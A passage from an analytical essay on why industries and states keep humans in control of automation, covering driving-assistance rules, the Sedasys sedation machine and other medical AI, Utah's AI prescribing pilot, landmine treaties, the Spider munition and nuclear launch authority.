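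The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. It also tightened control over software updates, and later that year it drafted a compulsory safety standard for Level 2. In December 2025 it approved the country's first Level 3 cars, from Changan and BAIC, for limited use. China made supervised automation harder to sell while beginning to allow cars that need less supervision. These rules make Level 2 more expensive, which reduces the advantage carmakers get from leaving the blame with the driver.

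### What would separate liability from cost

An insurance quote would be the most direct evidence of whether liability holds carmakers back. If an insurer offered to take over a carmaker's entire Level 3 liability for €200 a year per car, and the extra hardware cost several thousand euros, liability could not be the main direct obstacle. A quote of €5,000 a year would suggest that it was. Insurers and carmakers may already have such figures, but they have little reason to publish them.

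A change in the law would also help show whether liability holds carmakers back. If a country moved Level 3 liability from makers to owners and left its technical standards alone, carmakers deterred by lawsuits should return to Level 3, while those deterred by cost and weak demand should stay away. For comparison, researchers would have to track sales of the same model in a country that kept its old law, because cheaper sensors could revive Level 3 everywhere at once.

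Mercedes's planned 81 mph system could show whether liability holds the company back, without any new laws. The system would expose Mercedes to more serious crashes than Drive Pilot did, but it would also be useful on an open motorway. If Mercedes sells it under today's liability rules, Drive Pilot's main problem was probably the narrow conditions in which it worked. If Mercedes still tells drivers to watch the road even though the backup hardware is ready, regulators approve and buyers are willing to pay, liability is the better explanation.

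PACCAR faces a similar test. It is working with Aurora to install the next generation of Aurora's system in trucks on PACCAR's own assembly lines, and production of that hardware should begin in the second half of 2027. In 2025, PACCAR said it wanted someone in the driver's seat because of prototype parts. If it still wants someone there once the parts are finished, the prototypes were not its only concern.

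## Medicine: whether a profession can keep out a cheaper machine

A truck maker's objection held up Aurora's driverless trucks for fourteen months. Doctors are better placed than any single supplier to resist machines, because the law reserves much of their work for people with a licence. In 2016, Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys, a machine that could sedate patients for a fraction of an anaesthetist's fee. The hospitals that bought it saw little of that saving, which probably contributed more to its failure than anaesthetists' opposition did.

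### How Sedasys sedated patients

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a sedative that takes effect and wears off quickly. Too much can stop a patient's breathing, and the drug's US label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, who can be doctors or specialist nurses (both called "anaesthetists" here). Gastroenterologists who worked without an anaesthetist usually had a nurse give older drugs, midazolam and an opioid. Sedasys let them use propofol without adding an anaesthetist.

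The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked. A doctor or nurse entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes. It then tracked oxygen, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, and checked alertness by prompting the patient to squeeze a vibrating handset. When blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If oxygen fell much further or breathing stopped, the machine stopped the drug until someone restarted it.

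The machine could take only cautious steps on its own, so a person had to decide when to raise the dose. That person could order an extra dose even during an alarm, after a warning.

### What the trial left out

Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson division that made Sedasys, tested it in a trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007. Patients were randomly assigned to Sedasys or to the site's usual sedation, which a nurse gave under a gastroenterologist's direction.

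| Outcome | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen during colonoscopy | 5% of patients | 15% of patients |
| Low blood oxygen during upper endoscopy | 12% of patients | 17% of patients |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction with colonoscopy sedation, out of 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Sedation deeper than intended, both procedures | 2.4% of patients | 1.0% of patients |

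The trial's main measure combined how often, how far and for how long patients' oxygen levels fell. Sedasys did significantly better on it in colonoscopy, but not in upper endoscopy, where the doctor passes a camera down the throat.

The two groups received different drugs by different methods, so the trial could not separate the benefit of the machine from that of propofol. It also had no group sedated by an anaesthetist, the person the machine was supposed to replace.

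The FDA worried most about oversedation. Twelve Sedasys patients and five in the comparison group were sedated more deeply than intended, and some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. If both methods were equally likely to oversedate, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the trial gave reason for concern but did not establish that Sedasys oversedates more often.

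An outside panel backed approval by eight votes to two in 2009, but the FDA turned the machine down the following year. It asked for data with anaesthetists in the control group, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, and the company replied that the agency had never raised this before. Johnson & Johnson appealed, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports. Approval came in May 2013, five years after the application, with these conditions:

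- Patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild illness.
- Sedation could be no deeper than moderate.
- One trained member of the team had to attend to the sedation and nothing else.
- An anaesthetist had to be on site and immediately available.

Two further studies could have removed the last condition. The first was to follow 866 patients to see whether staff responded to the machine's alarms, and a single confirmed failure could keep the condition in place. Veeva's *SEDASYS Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, a trial listing, gives that study's enrolment as 51. The second needed 7,430 patients to show, with 99% confidence, that anaesthetists had to rescue no more than one in 1,000. As in EASA's review of solo cruising, the burden of proof lay with the maker, which had to meet it before the machine could replace the anaesthetist.

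### Who would have kept the saving

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist, according to AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*. The machine itself could cost up to $200,000. Even at the smallest saving, $400 a procedure, it would have paid for itself after 500 procedures if one organisation had paid all the bills.

But American insurers typically pay a clinic one bundled sum for a colonoscopy, which has to cover equipment, supplies and drugs, while an anaesthetist bills the insurer separately. A clinic that switched to Sedasys therefore saved the insurer hundreds of dollars but had to pay for the machine's disposable parts out of its bundled sum. In the decision rule, s was positive for the insurer but negative for the clinic, and the clinic made the choice.

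Clinics that already worked without an anaesthetist had no anaesthetist's fee to save. The machine could offer their patients a quicker recovery, but saving a few minutes afterwards helped little if the machine took longer to set up.

The same payment rules helped increase the use of anaesthetists. Ready (2016), in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*, cites RAND reports that the share of colonoscopies involving an anaesthetist rose from about 14% in 2003 to more than 30% in 2009 and nearly 50% in 2013. Clinics were therefore using more of these expensive specialists while Ethicon was seeking approval for its machine. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year, and if half involve an anaesthetist, the anaesthetists' fees total between $4 billion and $14 billion. Gwern's argument predicts that a saving of that size should attract competitors, but those who could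 buy the machine would not have received the saving.

### How much the anaesthetists' opposition mattered

The American Society of Anesthesiologists argued against Sedasys before the FDA's panel, objecting that safety data were lacking and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness (*ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, Becker's Hospital Review). After the approval, the society set up a committee to examine the restrictions and planned to meet Johnson & Johnson about supervision and training (*ASA launches response to FDA's approval of SEDASYS sedation system*, Becker's ASC Review).

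Johnson & Johnson made concessions to both the doctors and the FDA. *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (New Pittsburgh Courier, 2015) quotes the manager in charge of Sedasys calling its narrow approved use "comforting to anesthesiologists". The concession over on-site anaesthetists was expensive, because a clinic that has to keep one nearby has less reason to buy a machine that replaces one. It is unclear how much the profession influenced that concession, since the FDA had its own evidence of oversedation and might have demanded it anyway.

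The profession's resistance also weakened. The society issued guidelines for using the machine, and Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired its review, was preparing to try Sedasys at his own hospital when Ethicon withdrew it. He told AORN he was disappointed.

Sedasys also had faults as a product. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (a review of new sedatives and devices) lists three: the machine could lower the dose but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for busy endoscopy units, and moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. Two of these are complaints that the machine had too little freedom to act, so it may have been too limited to be convenient while still being autonomous enough to alarm regulators.

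Two of the four hospitals in the first launch came to different conclusions about Sedasys. Virginia Mason in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and happier patients. Loma Linda in California first used it for every eligible colonoscopy, then found that it added cost and set-up time and reserved it for patients who were hard to sedate by other means. Loma Linda's head of gastroenterology thought other hospitals might adopt Sedasys if Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, separated the anaesthesia fee from the procedure fee.

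Ethicon said that safety concerns played no part in its decision to withdraw, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* (2015) lists a recall in the FDA's most serious class that began ten months earlier and probably hurt sales. A lawyer and nurse anaesthetist quoted by AORN also suspected that hospitals feared lawsuits. Unlike these accounts, the payment rules explain why a hospital that thought the machine improved safety for some patients still cut back its use.

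### Whether anaesthetists made colonoscopy safer

The best evidence on the human alternative is unfavourable, though indirect. Karen Wernli and colleagues, whose study Ready describes, examined more than 3 million colonoscopies in people aged 40 to 64. Patients who had an anaesthetist were 13% more likely to suffer a complication within 30 days. Among patients who also had a polyp removed, those with an anaesthetist had a 26% higher risk of a punctured bowel.

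One explanation is that a deeply sedated patient cannot complain of pain, so the doctor gets no warning of too much pressure on the bowel wall. Apfelbaum suggested that doctors also work faster and more aggressively on such patients. Another possibility is that anaesthetists attended sicker patients, although the use of anaesthetists had spread well beyond high-risk cases.

The study compared anaesthetists with ordinary nurse-led sedation, so none of this shows that Sedasys was safer than an anaesthetist. The complications it counted were mostly bleeding, pain and perforation. An anaesthetist's special skill is rescuing a patient who stops breathing, which happens too rarely to affect the total much. An anaesthetist could therefore make the average procedure slightly riskier and still occasionally save a life. *Medical, political, and economic considerations for the use of MAC*, a review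 of sedation for endoscopy, finds little justification for giving every patient propofol and even less for requiring an anaesthetist to give it.

Sedasys is a poor example of an industry holding back for safety. Judged by the four tests, it was a real alternative, but it saved no money for the clinics deciding whether to use it, and nobody had shown that sedation by a human was safer.

### A machine that diagnoses without a doctor

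In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system with more autonomy than Sedasys. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, and no clinician checks its conclusion. Clinic staff with about four hours' training photograph the patient's eyes. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough, then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for another test in a year.

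Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that had better images. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% discussed with the FDA in advance. Among 1,000 such patients, about 238 would have more than mild disease. The system would miss about 30 of them and unnecessarily send about 71 other patients to a specialist.

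Eye specialists had caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies that used the same standard. They had examined different patients, so their results can't be compared directly with the machine's, and Abràmoff created the system. But unlike Ethicon's trial, this one compared the machine with a demanding standard for the job it was taking over.

The machine also checks for fewer problems than a specialist does. It did not flag six patients with signs that can indicate glaucoma, another cause of blindness, because it was not designed to. People who use the machine instead of seeing a specialist lose that wider examination, but it is a clear gain for those who would otherwise have had none. AOP's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024) reports that fewer than two-thirds of Americans with diabetes have an eye examination each year.

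### Payment and liability for the eye test

IDx-DR's maker dealt with the two problems that had troubled Sedasys's buyers. Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, explain how it set the price. If Medicare pays v_c for a specialist's examination and only a share c of patients has one, then testing everybody for the same total spending allows a price per patient of

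v_e = v_c × c

Multiplying v_c ($175) by c (about 30%) gives about $52.50, and the company charged $55. From January 2022, Medicare paid clinics that used the machine $45 to $64 per test, under a billing code written for autonomous eye screening, so the clinics could cover their costs.

The maker also accepts contractual liability for the machine's performance, in line with the American Medical Association's policy on autonomous AI. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. A patient might lose some sight if the test misses a case, but a single test can't physically injure anyone the way a car or an overdose can, which probably makes the risk easier to insure.

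Even so, few patients have had the test. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) searched the records of nearly 5 million people with diabetes. Fewer than 5% had eye imaging of any kind (*Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Ophthalmology Times), and AI accounted for only 0.09% of eye examinations (*Doctors rarely use AI-assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*). These records end in 2023, and the maker has since reported placing its system in more than 1,000 clinics. Three systems had FDA clearance by 2026, but *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Retinal Physician) warns that clearance does not make a system ready for everyday use.

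Professional resistance is an unlikely cause of this slow start. Eye specialists lose some routine examinations to the machine but gain patients who need treatment and would not otherwise have come. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports more referrals to specialists among people whom AI had screened. The machine has approval, a payment code, a maker that accepts liability and no organised opposition, yet it still spreads slowly. Slow sales of Sedasys are therefore weak evidence that it failed because anaesthetists opposed it.

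### Why radiology AI still advises

Most radiology AI marks a suspicious area or moves an urgent scan up the queue, and a radiologist still signs the report. Yet radiologists might seem easier to replace than anaesthetists, since they work mostly with digital images and the patient is often elsewhere. A few products do work alone. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European approval since 2022 to report chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal.

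The strongest evidence for such tools comes from radiologists working with them. Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, used AI to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists and which needed only one. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44% (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI against 1.76 without it (*The Lancet*, 2026). At least one radiologist still read every scan, and most scans had only one reader, so the trial cannot show what would happen without radiologists.

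Under Europe's practice of double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram, so the Swedish hospitals could remove one and keep the other in charge. American hospitals generally have a single radiologist read each mammogram, so the same saving would mean removing the only human reader.

American payment rules discourage hospitals from having software read scans without a physician. Medicare pays a fee for a physician's interpretation of a scan, and a hospital that did without the physician could not claim that fee. Payment for the software is inconsistent. Abràmoff and colleagues describe a three-year Medicare supplement for AI that detects strokes on scans. It covers at most 65% of the cost and goes to a hospital only if the patient's stay has cost more than the standard payment. In July 2025 Medicare was still asking for comments on how it should pay for medical software in general.

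Malpractice liability also gives hospitals a reason to keep physicians reviewing diagnoses. Mousa (2025), in an essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*, reports that some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign reports could therefore have to pay for the software's mistakes itself. Demand for radiologists has meanwhile grown, and US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

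The law may also weaken the human check it preserves. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 50% when AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when AI had caught it. The risk of liability therefore gives radiologists a financial reason, in addition to automation bias, to go along with AI's warnings, including false ones.

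### Laws that reserve a decision

Some legislatures have reserved particular decisions for clinicians. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Like Sedasys's designers, the legislators worried mainly about errors in one direction, in this case refusing care that a patient needs.

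Software can reject a claim for almost nothing, and each rejection saves the insurer the price of the treatment. The law requires a person to make the decision but can't guarantee that the person thinks about it. ProPublica (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120's requirement to consider individual circumstances addresses this problem if regulators check how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the software.

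Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The law protects people in distress from untested chatbots and therapists from much cheaper competition. It makes no exception for a chatbot that performs as well as a therapist in trials.

### What a licence protects

Licensing protects both patients and incomes, and the wording of a rule often shows which matters more. If a rule requires a skill, anyone who learns it can do the work. Part of the FDA's Sedasys approval took this approach, letting gastroenterology teams give propofol after training in its effects and in keeping a patient's airway open. Requiring a professional title, as the locomotive engineers' union wants for train crews, also excludes competent people who lack the title.

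It also matters whether evidence can change the rule. The FDA said in advance what results would let clinics use Sedasys without an anaesthetist on site. Those results were demanding, but not obviously a pretext, because a patient who stops breathing can die within minutes. Illinois's ban will stay the same whatever researchers find, unless legislators revisit it.

SB 1120 does little for doctors' incomes, since it only requires insurers to employ some reviewers. It does much more for patients whose insurers profit from refusing treatment. The case for having anaesthetists at routine colonoscopies is weaker. According to an editorial published with Wernli's study, the practice is profitable for anaesthetists and some endoscopists, and other outcomes are no better or worse.

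Payment rules may have more influence than licences on which machines doctors accept. Licensing rules can keep a machine out only while regulators and legislators support them, but a machine that loses money for its user will fail even if it is legal. And if Medicare paid hospitals as much for an AI's reading of a scan as for a radiologist's, hospitals would have a strong reason to lobby against the rules that require a radiologist.

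### Utah loosens the rule in stages

On 5 October, Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The state already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a clinician had made the original decision to prescribe those, which Nolla's AI now makes itself.

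Physicians withdraw in three stages. The last column applies the rule of thumb for trials without failures, assuming that reviewers notice every serious error and find none:

| Patients | What a physician does | Error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | Above about 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Above about 0.6% |
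| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Reviewing the choice afterward seems reasonable for acne creams. A wrong choice might irritate someone's skin or leave the acne untreated, and a physician who spots it a few days later can usually correct it. For a drug like propofol, this would be reckless because the review would come too late. An error rate of 0.6% would mean six serious mistakes in every 1,000 patients, six times the rate of rescues that the FDA was prepared to accept for Sedasys.

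Utah's scheme ends restraint in an orderly way, because after the first 100 patients, physicians no longer have to approve a prescription before the patient gets it. But it avoids the problem that worried critics of EASA's equivalence test, in which a new system can't gain the experience it needs to prove itself. Utah accepts a small risk to let the system gain that experience while physicians still check every case.

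Commercial pressure will grow as the pilot does. Reviewing 500 prescriptions costs a company little, but reviewing 500,000 would take a large staff, so Nolla and its successors will have good reason to want the same schedule for stronger medicines. The safeguard then depends on whether the state can put physicians back in charge of approvals after a bad weekly sample. If it can't, their withdrawal becomes permanent once a company reaches its 501st patient, however the AI performs afterward.

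## Weapons: whether restraint survives a rival who rejects it

Utah's regulators can order a company to put physicians back in charge of prescriptions, but nobody can give a similar order to a hostile army. A state that keeps people in control of its weapons must therefore accept that its enemy may not do the same. Landmines are a good test of whether states will accept this, because most countries agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and some have recently left the ban.

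### A landmine as an autonomous weapon

An ordinary anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or pulls its tripwire, perhaps decades after a soldier buried it. The soldier decided only where to put it, and nobody decided to attack that person. The mine is highly autonomous but has almost no capability, since it can't tell a soldier from a child. *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a National Research Council study for the US military, explains that armies use mines because they can delay or kill an enemy autonomously while friendly troops stay at a safe distance.

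The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that a person sets off by touching or approaching them. It allows the Claymore, which a soldier fires by remote control. EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines* says that command-detonated mines like this one "require a human decision to explode".

The treaty allows mines that vehicles set off, even though no person decides when to detonate them. It bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves after a set time. According to the National Research Council, negotiators refused to exempt self-destructing mines partly because only the United States and a few western European countries had many of them, and an exemption might have led other countries to demand exceptions for their own weapons.

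Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That total includes casualties from other explosives and from mines that never expire, so it is weak evidence about the harm from self-destructing mines. The National Research Council judged that American self-destructing mines endangered civilians no more than other weapons did, and that some alternatives allowed by the treaty might be less humane. The safety case for human control is therefore strong for mines that never expire but weaker for the self-destructing mines the US military wanted to keep.

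### How the US Army took the autonomy out of Spider

The United States did not join the treaty, but President Clinton said it would if it could find alternatives to its mines. In 2001 the National Research Council assessed one alternative, an early version of the weapon now called Spider. An operator would watch the minefield through sensors and decide when to fire. The designers were also considering a "battlefield override switch", a software feature that would let the munitions fire by themselves. The council concluded that even without the switch, the system would work better than the Army's old M14 and M16 mines and would kill fewer friendly soldiers and civilians.

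A Spider field has up to 63 control units with six small grenade launchers each, so one remote station can command up to 378 grenades. In 2006 the station could either keep an operator in control or let the munitions respond to intruders on their own, according to *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E). Two years later, DOT&E reported that the Army had removed the autonomous mode because of congressional interest and budget decisions. In *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)* (Gourley, 2016), an Army manager said, "A person in the loop has to actually press the button to detonate it."

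Soldiers received Spider without the override, but its removal may be easy to reverse. Spider still has tripwires that detect people and launchers that can kill them, and the launchers fire only when an operator decides to. If restoring the override still takes only a software change, a later government could do it without designing a new weapon. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) points out that Spider differs from a landmine only as long as the human stays in the loop and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards.

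The Army planned to spend $513 million on 290,000 Spider munitions after $135 million of development, or a little over $2,200 each including development, according to a 2004 news report cited in Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*. That price covers the whole system, and nobody has published a separate figure for giving up autonomy. But the Pentagon had to revise the number of casualties it required Spider to inflict to match what the system could achieve with an operator. The Army also paid for two years of research to make up for the lost autonomy and delayed its full production contract by about nine months.

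In 2009 DOT&E found that the loss of autonomy and Spider's complexity together made it harder for a unit to control a munition field and fight with it. By 2010 DOT&E nevertheless considered Spider effective and lethal.

An enemy can increase that penalty by jamming the operator's radio link or shooting the operator, whereas a rival airline can only undercut the fares of an airline that keeps two pilots. The National Research Council warned that putting a person in the loop creates new vulnerabilities of this kind. Spider's early use in Afghanistan did not test those vulnerabilities against an army with modern jamming equipment. The US military also kept other mines that explode without an operator, so commanders had not given up autonomy altogether.

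### Five changes of American policy

US policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president since Clinton:

| Year | President | Where US forces could use anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Clinton | After 2003, only in Korea, unless mixed with anti-tank mines |
| 2004 | Bush | Anywhere, if the mines expire; until the end of 2010, other mines only in Korea |
| 2014 | Obama | Only in Korea |
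| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere, if the mines expire |
| 2022 | Biden | Only in Korea |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere, if the mines expire |

The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* announced the 2020 change in US landmine policy. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* explains that the change let regional commanders decide when to use mines. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) describes Biden's return to the main terms of the Ottawa Treaty outside Korea.

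These changes follow the party in the White House more closely than any change in America's enemies. Republican presidents loosened the rules and Democratic ones tightened them. Biden broke this pattern in November 2024, when he approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine despite his own policy against such transfers. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that his defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the Ukrainians needed help to slow the Russian advance. *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* (Stimson Center) reports that Biden approved a second batch twelve days later. A government that favoured the ban therefore set part of it aside when a friendly country was losing ground.

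The Pentagon's December 2025 memo (Department of War, 2025) says mines can delay an enemy "with reduced manpower requirements", which matters when the enemy has more soldiers. This reason resembles Gwern's argument about the cost of people. The memo ordered a new policy within 90 days and set interim rules.

Even so, the memo keeps some limits. US mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and the services may buy systems that an operator switches on when a threat appears and off when it passes. These limits protect civilians, but they also benefit the Army. The National Research Council had noted that American minefields sometimes killed American soldiers and could block a US advance.

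In March 2026, US forces reportedly scattered mines near villages in Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) identifies them from photographs as anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty allows. They came from the Gator system, which can also carry anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asks whether US forces used those too.

The Mine Ban Treaty may have influenced the United States even though it did not join. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that American forces had used anti-personnel mines only once since the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the country had produced no new ones. But no opponent in those years threatened to overrun American territory.

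### The exits by Russia's neighbours

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic exits took effect that December and the other two early in 2026. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearing charity MAG. UN News (2025) reported that all five governments cited the danger from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in that war.

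Ukraine, a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country withdraw during a war. The other members rejected the move but could not enforce their decision. UN News describes signs that Ukrainian forces laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently from drones.

Sharing a border with Russia explains these decisions well. Of the 166 members that Landmine Monitor (2025) counted before the exits took effect, eight have a land border with Russia. Five of them left, and Ukraine claimed to suspend its obligations. The other two are Belarus, a Russian ally, and Norway. None of the 158 members elsewhere withdrew. This contrast is too sharp to be a coincidence, although the five exits are not independent evidence, because the Baltic and Polish ministers made a joint recommendation and Finland followed within weeks.

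A country that mines its own border also puts its own people at risk. The state bears nearly all the harm, so λ in the decision rule is close to one. These governments still chose mines because the saving s now included a better chance of stopping an invasion. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines, and Poland has said it might need a million, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL.

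The remaining members are evidence that rivalry doesn't always end restraint. The treaty still binds 162 countries, including Lebanon, which joined as the five were leaving. Lebanon has a hostile neighbour, Israel, outside the treaty, and Norway faces Russia, as Finland does. Neither example is decisive, because Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, and Lebanon has suffered badly from mines that others laid. Most other members don't expect an invasion, so they give up little by accepting the ban.

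This resembles Schelling's finding that a group can gain from restraint even when outsiders refuse it, as long as the outsiders can't do too much damage. Russian mines in Ukraine don't weaken the defences of Portugal or Peru. The damage falls on Russia's neighbours, which are the countries that left the mine ban treaty. The other members expressed "regret" but imposed no penalty, and a group led by New Zealand complained that this wording was too weak.

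### Why leaders keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons

No general treaty requires human control of nuclear launch, and a machine could respond faster than a person. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than fifteen minutes. In that time, officers have to check the warning, reach the head of state and pass on an order.

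False alarms are a strong reason to accept the delay. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Suppose a warning system gives one convincing false alarm every ten years, while the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. About 99% of its alarms would then be false, so a machine that retaliated after every alarm would be about a hundred times more likely to start a war than to respond to a real attack.

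A nuclear state with missiles on hidden submarines also gains little from speed, because it can retaliate after an attack and doesn't have to launch before the enemy's warheads land. In the decision rule, s is small for such a country and the harm H includes its own destruction, so it would keep a person in control even if it cared nothing about people abroad.

Wanting to stay in command also gives leaders a reason for restraint. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, so that its own officers could not use them without authorisation. A president who won't let a general start a nuclear war alone has the same reason not to let a computer do it. This self-interest makes nuclear restraint more dependable than the landmine ban, but it also means that nuclear restraint is poor evidence that states will accept a disadvantage to protect others.

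### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system in advance.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
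3. If there had been explosions and the high command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If they gave the order, special rockets flew across the country and transmitted launch commands to the remaining missiles.

Soviet designers had also considered a version of Perimeter with no officers, but the leadership rejected it. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait to see whether a warning was real. It is unclear how much freedom the officers in the bunker had to refuse. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not disclosed how much of it is automatic today.

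### What the United States and China have said

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. They did not define human control or agree on a way to verify it. Neither side gave up much by promising this, because both already had good reasons to leave the decision to humans.

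The next statement was broader but less firm. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this principle is about AI in general.

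Requiring human approval for all military decisions would demand far more than requiring it for nuclear launch. A person who approves every drone strike slows an army down and mostly protects people on the other side. States have been reluctant to accept binding limits on autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the two countries' resistance made an agreement on international rules doubtful. AI companies can restrict military use of their own models, but they can't bind a foreign army that has other suppliers.

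Human control can also become a formality. A president who has six minutes to decide and sees only a computer's assessment of the attack may have little more influence than the bystander who presses a defibrillator's button. Neither the 2024 statement nor Bessent's description of the 2026 agreement says how much a machine may do before the person decides.

### How anyone could check

Investigators can photograph landmines, trace them to a manufacturer and count the stocks a country destroys. Human Rights Watch used such evidence to identify the type of mine in Iran. A photograph would not show whether a Spider's software lets it fire by itself, and its owner could change the software the day after an inspection.

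Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would record the evidence and the human decision behind each attack, and deposit a coded fingerprint of the record with an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would have to produce a matching record. It could not rewrite the record afterwards, but it could fail to register an attack or have an operator approve everything without looking. A weapon's speed is another clue, because one that fires a tenth of a second after detecting a target can't have waited for a person to approve the shot. A slower one, though, might have a built-in delay.

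Nuclear command systems are harder to inspect, because whatever shows an inspector that a person is in control might also show an enemy how to cut that person off. Governments could describe their procedures to each other and let observers attend exercises, but a state could still switch to a different procedure in a crisis.

### What would show that a norm binds in war

A convincing case of restraint would be a state that still required human approval when it was in danger of losing a war and had a working autonomous weapon that would help. The closest case for landmines is Ukraine, where signs of new mine use suggest that the ban did not hold. Spider would face a similar test if American troops used it against an army that could jam its signals. If the Pentagon then restored the autonomous mode within months, that would suggest it had removed the mode only because it could do without it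 in peacetime.

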